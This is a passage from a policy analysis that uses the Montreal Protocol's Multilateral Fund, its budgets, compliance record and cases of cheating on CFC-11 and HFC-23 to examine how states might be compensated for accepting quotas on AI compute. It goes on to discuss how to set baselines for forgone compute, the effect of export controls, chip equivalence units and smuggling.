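Manufacturers also use HCFCs as feedstock, a raw material for other chemicals, and the Protocol does not limit that use. Without a further rule, an owner could have taken money to close a line and then kept making the same chemical to sell as feedstock. The agreement barred plants that received money from switching to feedstock production, and it required China to dismantle lines that produced only for controlled uses.

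UNEP announced one total for working and idle capacity, so the price of the idle part is unclear. If all of the first $95 million went to the five lines, the fund paid $1.61 per kilogram of output or $1.08 per kilogram of capacity. A settlement's apparent cost or savings can therefore depend on whether negotiators count what a plant makes or what it could make.

### Chips switched off and chips never bought

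CFC plants were unusually easy to value because they made a standard product with a known use and a market price, and the treaty set a date by which sales had to end. Demand had already collapsed in industrial countries. Chinese producers' exports grew for a time after their foreign competitors closed, but the 2010 deadline limited how far ahead anyone had to forecast. The market for compute has no scheduled end, and users keep finding new things to do with compute.

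The closure method can still work for chips that a company already owns. Suppose a quota forces a firm to switch off 10,000 chips. The firm has used them before, is retiring them early and is not allowed to replace them, which is very close to what the ozone clause describes. An auditor can count the chips and check their age, electricity bills and customer contracts. The lost profit is what the firm would have earned from the chips, minus the cost of running them.

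The payment may be easier to estimate for chips than for a chemical plant because chips become outdated quickly. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a chip with three useful years left is worth about two and a half times its yearly margin, compared with more than seven and a half times for the imaginary CFC plant with fifteen years left. The valuer would then subtract whatever the firm could get by selling the chips or moving them to a permitted use. As with feedstock, the agreement would need a rule to stop the firm from collecting the payment and then secretly using the chips again.

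The clause would not cover chips that nobody has bought, because nobody has "previously used" them and an auditor would have no records to inspect. The state in the earlier example would have had 6 million H100-equivalents and accepts a quota of 2 million, so it forgoes 4 million. If it owns 2.5 million when the agreement begins, it has to switch off half a million. The other 3.5 million, seven-eighths of its forgone compute, exist only in a forecast and would fall outside the clause.

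The clause would cover even the half-million chips for only three years, because by then their owner would have replaced them with newer ones. After that, the loss would again be a purchase that never happened, which the closure method cannot value. The method could therefore value losses only for the first three years of a ten-year quota. The CFC agreements had less of this problem because a chemical plant could easily last the ten years they covered.

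Some cases fall in between. Chips in a warehouse resemble China's idle production lines, since inspectors can count them and the owner could start using them at any time. A firm order at least has a price and perhaps a cancellation charge, but a target in a government's five-year plan has neither, and the government could set it as high as it liked.

Paying only for installed chips would encourage states to buy as many as they could before an agreement took effect. A cut-off date like the fund's would discourage that, but a state that had few chips and expected to buy many would receive the least, even though it might have the most to give up.

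China and India were in much the same position in 1990, and the Protocol dealt with this partly by letting them increase their use of CFCs for most of the decade before it required a freeze. China went from importing much of its supply to producing nearly all of it. The fund then paid to close plants, some of which might not have existed when the London meeting agreed to create the fund. Because of the delay, auditors could inspect some of the production that they would otherwise have had to forecast. Negotiators could do the same for compute by letting states build first and paying them to stop later, but they would have to accept the growth in compute that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

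## What the fund has raised, and how far it explains compliance

By December 2025 the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP. That is about $420,000 a project and $125 million a year. Over the same period developing countries stopped using nearly all their CFCs and cut their use of most other chemicals that the Protocol covers. A similar fund might persuade states to accept compute quotas if the payments were the main reason for these cuts, but it might achieve much less if trade restrictions and cheap substitutes mattered more.

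### Thirteen budgets

The members negotiate a budget, or replenishment, every three years. It consists of new contributions, money left over from earlier periods and interest.

| Period | New contributions, $ million | Left over and interest, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
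| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Donors agreed to contribute about $5.2 billion for 1991 to 2026. This figure counts only new contributions, because adding up the total budgets would count money carried over between periods twice. From 1994 to 2026, new contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million per three-year period, so they lost much of their value to inflation. The total budget jumped to $965 million for 2024–2026, more because of unspent money than larger contributions. Members had earlier agreed to hold back $246 million from 2018–2020 for use after 2023.

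The fund divides the bill using the United Nations' budget scale, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22 per cent. The United States is the largest donor, followed by Japan, Germany, Britain and France. At the cap, the American share of the $360 million for 2027 to 2029 would be about $26 million a year, roughly twice its 1991 level. China pays the second-largest share of the UN's regular budget but owes the fund nothing, because the Protocol still counts it as a developing country.

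Some donors have paid late or not at all. Russia and other former Soviet states ran up arrears to the fund in the 1990s, when their economies were collapsing. Contributions also arrive late at the separate trust fund that covers the treaty's secretariat and meetings. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), a note for the members' November meeting, assumes in its cash projections for that trust fund that 70 to 80 per cent of contributions will arrive. One delegate called the arrears the "root cause" of the treaty's financial problems, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The trust fund's whole budget for 2027 is only $5.8 million, and a state that gave up compute in return for yearly payments would have to rely on the same governments to pay far larger sums.

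### The Kigali settlement

In November 2026 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, to set the budget for 2027 to 2029. TEAP had already estimated what developing countries would need in order to comply, starting from the cuts the treaty requires. HCFC use must be 97.5 per cent below the baseline by 2030. For HFCs, most developing countries must be 10 per cent below their baselines by 2029, while India and nine others only have to freeze their use by 2028.

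TEAP then multiplied the tonnes to be cut by the fund's rates per kilogram and subtracted its allowance for foreign-owned factories. It added the cost of the plans the committee had already approved and $129 million for standing costs, such as the government offices that run the programme in each country. In May 2026 the total came to between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion.

More than half of the $473 million difference between those figures comes from when HFC funding is paid. TEAP calculated that funding for the nine years to 2035 and divided it among three budgets in two ways. Paying more of it early adds $268 million to the budget for 2027 to 2029 without changing the nine-year cost. Pricing HCFC factories at the ceiling rates instead of past averages adds $122 million, and the higher HFC rates for small firms add the other $83 million.

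Donors criticised the estimate when TEAP presented it in Bangkok in July. The American delegation called some scenarios "maximalist". In response to its questions, TEAP confirmed that it had measured cuts from each country's baseline rather than from current use, as its instructions required. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes that uses only 850 has already met a 10 per cent cut, yet the estimate could still include money for making it. Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 developing countries outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, and TEAP conceded that this was optimistic. Australia and the United States added that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed.

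China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their needs were growing and that the budget should match TEAP's assessment. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the estimate to cover every aspect of compliance, including digital tools and the handling of used refrigerants. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the two sides eventually agreed to have TEAP draw on the fund's actual costs over the past six years.

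The revised range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so two months of further work had lowered each end by about 4 per cent. At the Kigali meeting, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked for an ambitious budget because, she said, "everything else depends on" resources.

On Saturday 7 November, the negotiators settled on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and $335 million was left over, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total is $535 million below the bottom of TEAP's range and almost $1 billion below the top. It is the second-largest budget in the fund's history, but it contains the smallest new contributions since 1991–1993. The secretariat called the support "adequate", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said it did not reflect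 real needs.

The shortfall will probably fall on HFC work. If HCFC work and standing costs take the lowest amounts in TEAP's May estimate, they will use $580 million and leave $115 million for HFCs, compared with TEAP's lowest estimate of $702 million. But $115 million over three years is about $38 million a year, which is more than the fund has spent on HFCs so far. It put $295.6 million into that work in the ten years after the Kigali Amendment, or about $30 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* (2026).

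The fund's past spending is a poor guide to what it will need, because the committee agreed the rates for converting HFC factories only in December 2024, and countries could hardly have spent much on factories before then. Donors could reasonably ask why they should add money when the fund had not spent what it had. But if countries are now ready to start, some will have to wait for the next budget, for which TEAP already expected a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

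Aid budgets in general were also shrinking. Eckstein (2026), in *Multilateral climate funds*, reports that pledges to the Global Environment Facility, another fund for developing countries, fell from about $5.3 billion to $3.9 billion. New money for the ozone fund fell by almost a third. Counting costs carefully evidently gave recipients only limited protection against such cuts, even under a treaty that promises to meet "all agreed" costs.

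### Deadlines met and missed

The members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, and nearly all of them did so, apart from small amounts for medical inhalers. They are also well on the way to ending HCFCs, and TEAP found that most had already submitted the last stage of their plans to do so.

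Early results on HFCs are encouraging. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, allAfrica reported. Almost all members met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world HFC production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries the fall began in 2023.

When a country misses a target, its case goes to a ten-member Implementation Committee. The usual remedy is a plan with new yearly limits and help meeting them. The full membership can also issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemical with other members.

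Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for industrial countries, which could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and the Global Environment Facility and other donors paid for conversions and later for closing its factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

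No country lost its trading rights until November 2025, when the members suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs. UN sanctions over its weapons programmes had made it hard for the fund's agencies to deliver equipment there. North Korea's failure to comply is some evidence that the fund's help mattered, though such an isolated country differs from other recipients in many ways.

The gentle approach seems to have worked with governments that reported their own problems. But it depends on those reports being true, and scientists found the two most serious discrepancies by measuring the air.

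### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing foam, lasts about half a century in the atmosphere. Nobody was supposed to make it after 2010, except for minor exempted uses. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it, but less each year, so scientists could predict roughly how fast its concentration should fall.

Montzka, Dutton, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, based on air samples from monitoring sites worldwide. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, to produce those readings. More of the extra gas was found in the northern hemisphere, and air reaching Hawaii suggested that it came from eastern Asia.

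Two other lines of evidence narrowed down the source. The environmental group EIA approached Chinese foam companies and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. Companies said it was cheaper and made better foam than the legal alternative. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues, 2019) combined spikes in the gas measured on one South Korean and one Japanese island with wind records to trace the air's origin. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

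That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world, so the source of the remainder is uncertain. Illegal production was probably larger than the extra emissions, since most of the gas in insulating foam stays there for years.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers, prosecuted some offenders and promised tighter monitoring. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, and later measurements found that emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level. The members passed decisions on the emissions in 2018 and 2019 but never brought a formal non-compliance case against China, in effect relying on publicity and China's own enforcement.

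The episode shows that paying for closures and conversions gives nobody a reason to look for new plants, even though inspectors could check that the plants the fund had paid to close stayed closed. A small workshop can make CFC-11 from common chemicals. Illegal chip factories would be much harder to hide, because advanced chips require machines that very few companies can build. Existing chips would be easier to hide than factories, and air samples could not show that a country was using more compute than it reported.

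Even for gases, independent measurement has been hard to extend. By 2025, experts had selected ten locations for possible new stations. In Kigali, the members discussed putting stations in regions that lack them but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. EcoPortal reports that potential hosts worried about legal liability and control of the data. Governments that hesitate to host an air-sampling station may well object to cameras in their data centres.

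### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants can burn the gas at a modest cost instead of releasing it. Some had earned carbon credits for doing so before the Kigali Amendment made destruction compulsory "to the extent practicable".

China and India, the main producers, reported large increases in HFC-23 destruction from 2015. Stanley, Say, Mühle and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of hydrofluorocarbon-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that world emissions should have fallen to about 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Their air measurements implied emissions of 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record. The difference has the warming effect of about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

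Unlike the CFC-11 case, this one is unresolved. Plants may have destroyed less than they reported, or some of the gas may come from producers or processes that the reports miss. According to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, discrepancies between measured and reported emissions were among the more contentious subjects at the members' 2025 meeting. In Kigali a year later, the members encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis.

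TEAP's May estimate included only $11.8 million for HFC producers and HFC-23 together, about 1 per cent of the total. Burning the gas costs little by the fund's standards, so lack of money seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The problem is that owners save money by switching the incinerator off, and outsiders have difficulty noticing. Paying for compute to be left idle would create a similar incentive to cheat every day.

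### What else could have caused compliance

Some governments cut their use of the chemicals without any help from the fund. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, studied the CFC cuts that 61 countries made in the late 1980s, before the fund existed. They found that richer countries cut more, and that the pattern was consistent with countries acting in their own interest. Mexico was the first country to ratify the Protocol, in 1988, when developing countries had been promised extra time to comply but no fund.

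Self-interest was a powerful motive for rich countries. The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reproduces US government estimates from 1988 that put the Protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion, largely from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. The figures depend on how one values lives saved far in the future, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if these estimates were much too high.

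The calculation looked less favourable for China and India. They were poorer, had other urgent uses for the money and expected less skin cancer, which is rarer among people with darker skin. They also stood to benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they joined. Self-interest alone could not have been relied on to make them give up their growing industries.

South Korea also had developing-country status but agreed not to draw on the fund. It joined in 1992 and gave up CFCs by the 2010 deadline. The country exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and members could ban imports of products containing CFCs from countries outside the protocol. The trade threat and the longer timetable for developing countries seem to have been enough. But South Korea was much richer than China or India and depended more on exports, so its example does not show that they would have done the same.

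The industry's structure helped as well. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments had few firms to regulate, and those firms could expect to sell the replacements. Some users saved money by switching. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them. The 44 Indian foam firms that converted without the fund's support are further evidence that a national ban could work when a substitute was affordable. Where the legal gas cost more and inspectors were absent, as in Shandong, some firms went back to CFC-11.

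Barrett argues that the trade restrictions and payments worked together. If only a few countries belong to a treaty, an outsider loses little by being unable to trade with them. As more join, the outsider's market shrinks, and at some point it does better by joining too. The threat to restrict trade is also believable, because banning imports from outsiders protects members' own industries and stops production from moving abroad. Payments help bring in poor countries that would otherwise lose by joining, and they make it easier to justify threatening those countries with a trade ban.

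Barrett's argument, which rests on game theory and the treaty's history, explains why the combination was effective but does not measure how much each part contributed.

In *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund: Partial Success Story*, DeSombre and Kauffman (1996) concluded that the promise of money had helped bring important developing countries into the treaty, but that slow spending and disputes over incremental costs had limited what the fund achieved in practice. They wrote three years before developing countries' first CFC limit took effect, so they could judge participation much better than compliance.

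ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) examined the fund's projects after most of the CFC work had ended. It judged the fund effective and found that completed projects had generally delivered the cuts they promised. Such an evaluation can show that a factory received a grant and stopped using CFCs, but it cannot easily show that the factory would have continued without the grant. The factory's government had already accepted a deadline, and almost every developing country was eligible for help, so there is no comparable group of unfunded countries.

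The timing of the HFC cuts is some evidence that the fund explains only part of them. Use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, more than a year before the committee agreed what it would pay to convert factories. Grants at those rates cannot have caused the initial fall. However, the fund had already paid for licensing systems and training, and firms may have acted because they expected help later. Cheaper substitutes and foreign customers' rules are other possible causes.

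The case for the fund is strongest on China and India's participation and on the closure of chemical plants. Trade restrictions gave the two governments a reason to join but gave plant owners no reason to close early. China shut its last CFC plants two and a half years ahead of the deadline, after the fund had agreed to pay for the closures. The case for crediting the fund with most of the 99.5 per cent is much weaker, because that figure includes everything rich countries gave up at their own expense.

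A compute agreement would share some of these advantages. Very few companies make advanced chips, so members that controlled the supply could threaten outsiders with a greater loss than that of an export market for refrigerators. But a state that accepted a low quota would have no cheap substitute for compute, and it might not believe that the limit made it safer. A payment would then have to make up for both problems, which the ozone fund usually did not have to do.

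## How to measure the compute a country gives up

A state's forgone compute has to be worked out year by year, because both the compute it would have had (its baseline) and its quota can change:

*Forgone compute in a year = baseline for that year − quota for that year*

*Total forgone compute = the sum of these differences over the years of the agreement*

Suppose a state would have had 3 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 5 million in the second, but its quota is 2 million in both. It forgoes 1 million in the first year and 3 million in the second, for a total of 4 million H100-equivalent-years. But it forgoes buying only 3 million chips, because the 3 million missing in the second year include the 1 million it did not buy in the first. Multiplying H100-equivalent-years by a sale price, or missed purchases by a yearly rental price, would distort the payment, because the rental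 price applies to years of use and the sale price to purchases.

The baseline is the obvious point of dispute, but the quota can also be hard to determine, because an agreement could restrict AI without limiting how many chips a state owns.

### What the limit takes away

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft agreement to limit training, the process in which chips adjust a model until it performs well. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000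 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

A thousand H100s working at half speed would reach the 10²⁴ training limit in a little over three weeks. A state with 2 million H100s could keep them all and run existing models for its businesses. Counting chips would put its forgone compute at zero, but it would have given up training anything on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount of compute. Its loss would be the difference between what the chips would have earned in training and what they earn in permitted work.

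The limit could also change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the treaty's director-general change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. If the limit were lowered, a payment fixed at signing would be too small unless governments renegotiated it each time.

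"Plan A", which the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let the world's compute keep growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would move nearly all chips to data centres that both countries could audit. Companies could still train and sell AI, but only below a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The American share of the total would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent.

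The United States would end up with more than 4,000 times as much compute as it started with. But if it would otherwise have kept 80 per cent of the same world total, it would have forgone more than half of that baseline. China's forgone compute would be negative. The richest party would therefore have the largest claim, which people who propose compensation are unlikely to intend.

Forethought worries that so much compute would make an arms race much faster if the deal collapsed. It leans towards an alternative that bans new chips and chip factories and lets software improve slowly. This is the closest of these proposals to a compute quota. A state could continue its present uses but would give up growth in compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to destroy many existing chips and dismantle the supply chain, and accepted that compensating the companies would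 be expensive.

### Who has how much

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. About 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Applied to Stanford's total, those shares come to roughly 12 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.7 million for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent, which would be fewer than a million.

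Estimates of China's compute vary widely, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* adds up only the clusters that researchers have found. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
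|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, imports | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | about 10% |
| Europe 2031 | Electrical power of the chips | about 11% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, smuggled or not, plus chips rented abroad | about 14% |
| Epoch AI, clusters | Known clusters, May 2025 | 15% |

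ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese manufacturers supplied about 900,000 of these, about 450,000 were imported legally, and about 450,000 were smuggled. The largest part, roughly a million, is in foreign data centres, many of them in south-east Asia. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, an agreement would have to assign them to either China's baseline or Malaysia's. Otherwise both governments could claim payment for the same chips.

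China's plans are even harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for existing Chinese systems as lower bounds, and it left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

### One country, two baselines

The simplest baseline is the number of chips a state owns on a given date. Inspectors could verify most of that count. But it leaves out any chips the state would have bought later. That omission could be large, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

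A trend baseline would extend past growth into the future, so the result depends on how long that growth lasts. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year for three years. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce.

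The table shows the difference for China if it starts with 2 million H100-equivalents and accepts a three-year quota of 1.6 million, a cut of a fifth. Figures are in millions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: past stock | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Forgone compute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Baseline: growth of 2.25 times a year | 4.5 | 10.1 | 22.8 | |
| Forgone compute | 2.9 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 32.6 |

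The trend baseline makes the claim 27 times larger. At an arbitrary $1,000 per H100-equivalent-year, China would receive $32.6 billion under the trend baseline, compared with $1.2 billion under the other. The larger sum is about six times what donors agreed to give the ozone fund for 1991 to 2026. Almost two-thirds of the trend claim comes from the third year, which is the hardest to forecast. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the trend claim would fall from 32.6 million to 9.5 million H100-equivalent-years.

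Companies often announce more than they build, so announced plans can overstate the compute a country gives up, even though they look more concrete than a trend. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly secured the right to buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and its planned campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million B200s, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the country could claim to be forgoing more than 6 million H100-equivalents at this one site, over twice ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. Europe 2031 warns that very large projects outside the United States and Europe may be more likely to go unfinished.

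Negotiators could instead set each state's baseline as a share of the world's compute in proportion to its economy. Europe has about 5 per cent of the compute and, by Europe 2031's estimate, 25 per cent of world output, so its baseline would rise fivefold. That would help states that started late, but it would also pay European governments for chips their companies showed little sign of buying. Someone would still have to forecast the world total without the agreement, since the agreement would reduce it.

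### Chips that a rival already refuses to sell

The trend baseline assumes that China could buy as many chips as it wanted, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese buyers, and the United States restricted those too, in 2023 and 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump reversed course and announced that American firms could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The rule that followed in January could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). By May, officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes'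 *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity of H200 chips actually shipped to China was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). This was partly because the Chinese government was licensing imports itself and making companies keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US allowed them to buy (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Sales then reached $2.4 billion in one quarter before Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's next forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*,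 2026).

China's baseline for 2026 could include 879,000 licensed chips or only the much smaller number delivered. Paying China for chips that its own government turned away would be hard to justify. It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include chips that the US government refused to license.

The argument against paying China for chips that export controls already block follows from the fund's comparison of complying with not complying. If the controls would have stayed in place anyway, China would not have had those chips, so forgoing them costs it nothing. Controls also greatly lower the baseline. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. By contrast, McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million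 imported H200s would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

China could reply that this lets the payer set the price. If the United States pays less when China has fewer chips, it can save money by tightening its controls just before the negotiations. The controls are also temporary, as their history shows, and the next president might reverse them. By accepting a quota in a treaty, China would give up the chance of buying the chips later, even if that chance was small.

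A compromise would weight denied chips by the probability that China would have obtained them. Suppose that in some year China would have 10 million H100-equivalents with free trade and 4 million with controls, and its quota is 2 million. Its forgone compute is 8 million if denied chips count and 2 million if they don't. If the controls had a 40 per cent chance of ending, the expected baseline would be 6.4 million and the claim 4.4 million. This fits the fund's comparison better than assuming that controls will last for ever, because American policy might also change in a world without the agreement. But each side would pick the probability that suited it, and the evidence has conflicted within a single year.

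Countries other than China have this problem too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited each of a large group of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to importing about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that a country could double its cap by adopting American chip controls. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Emirates, which had been capped at 50,000 over three years, could then import a reported 500,000 a year, though the amount the country wanted to buy had not changed.

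### When a payment enlarges the baseline

A state that expects to be paid for giving something up has a reason to acquire more of it first. Makers of HCFC-22 produced more of their waste gas, HFC-23, so that they could be paid for destroying it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, projects in developing countries could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Under the rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits, which companies in rich countries bought.

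The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, with HFC-23 waste equal to 3 per cent of that amount, would have had 300 tonnes of HFC-23 to burn. Burning it would have earned the owner about €35 million a year at €10 a credit. Halving the waste by adjusting the process would have cost the owner more than €17 million a year in lost credits.

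The scheme's officials foresaw some of this, so they admitted only plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 and limited the waste that could earn credits to 3 per cent of output. The cut-off stopped companies from building new plants to collect credits, but existing plants could still produce more waste, up to the limit. Lambert Schneider's 2011 evaluation of the projects found plants that produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Officials lowered the limit to 1 per cent that year, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

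Inflating a stock of chips would cost much more than making extra waste gas. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, according to the MIRI draft, so nobody would buy one just to collect $1,000 a year for switching it off. But a state that wanted chips anyway could buy them sooner. A cut-off date like the ozone fund's would prevent this only if governments set it before anyone expected an agreement, and detailed drafts have been public since 2025. Chips are also so useful that an auditor could not tell whether a government had bought them to use or to bargain with.

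Governments could still inflate their forecasts even with a cut-off date for chips. To prevent this, negotiators could count only projects with signed chip orders and a power connection by that date. For a trend baseline, they could use one world growth rate from earlier years, which no small country could have influenced much. That rate would give a less accurate estimate for any country about to grow unusually fast or slowly.

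### Better chips under the same quota

The unit can also change the size of a claim. The MIRI treaty text defines an H100-equivalent by operations on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That figure equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speech meant 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it meant 8-bit ones.

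Raw speed is a poor measure of some chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, and counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20's high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models, so China might reasonably object to a payment that counted about seven H20s as one H100.

The problem grows as states replace old chips with faster ones. In leading clusters, the performance of each chip has grown 1.6 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. If an agreement capped the number of chips, a state that replaced all of them after three years could have four times the compute without exceeding its quota. A cap in H100-equivalents would account for faster chips, but not for increases in the work that each unit of compute can support. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026,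 the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. Each H100-equivalent therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

Better software has a similar effect on training. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ limit to become more capable as methods improve, which is partly why they would also restrict research. A state could therefore give up the same number of H100-equivalents each year while its quota became more useful. Negotiators could update the unit every few years, but payments would then depend on the new conversion rates, and states with old chips would prefer different rates from states with new ones.

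### Chips that nobody declares

Inspectors can subtract a quota from a baseline only if they know how much compute the state actually has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The median was 530,000 when Epoch AI worked from alleged thefts and diversions, and 700,000 when it worked from the number of dealers in China and their sales.

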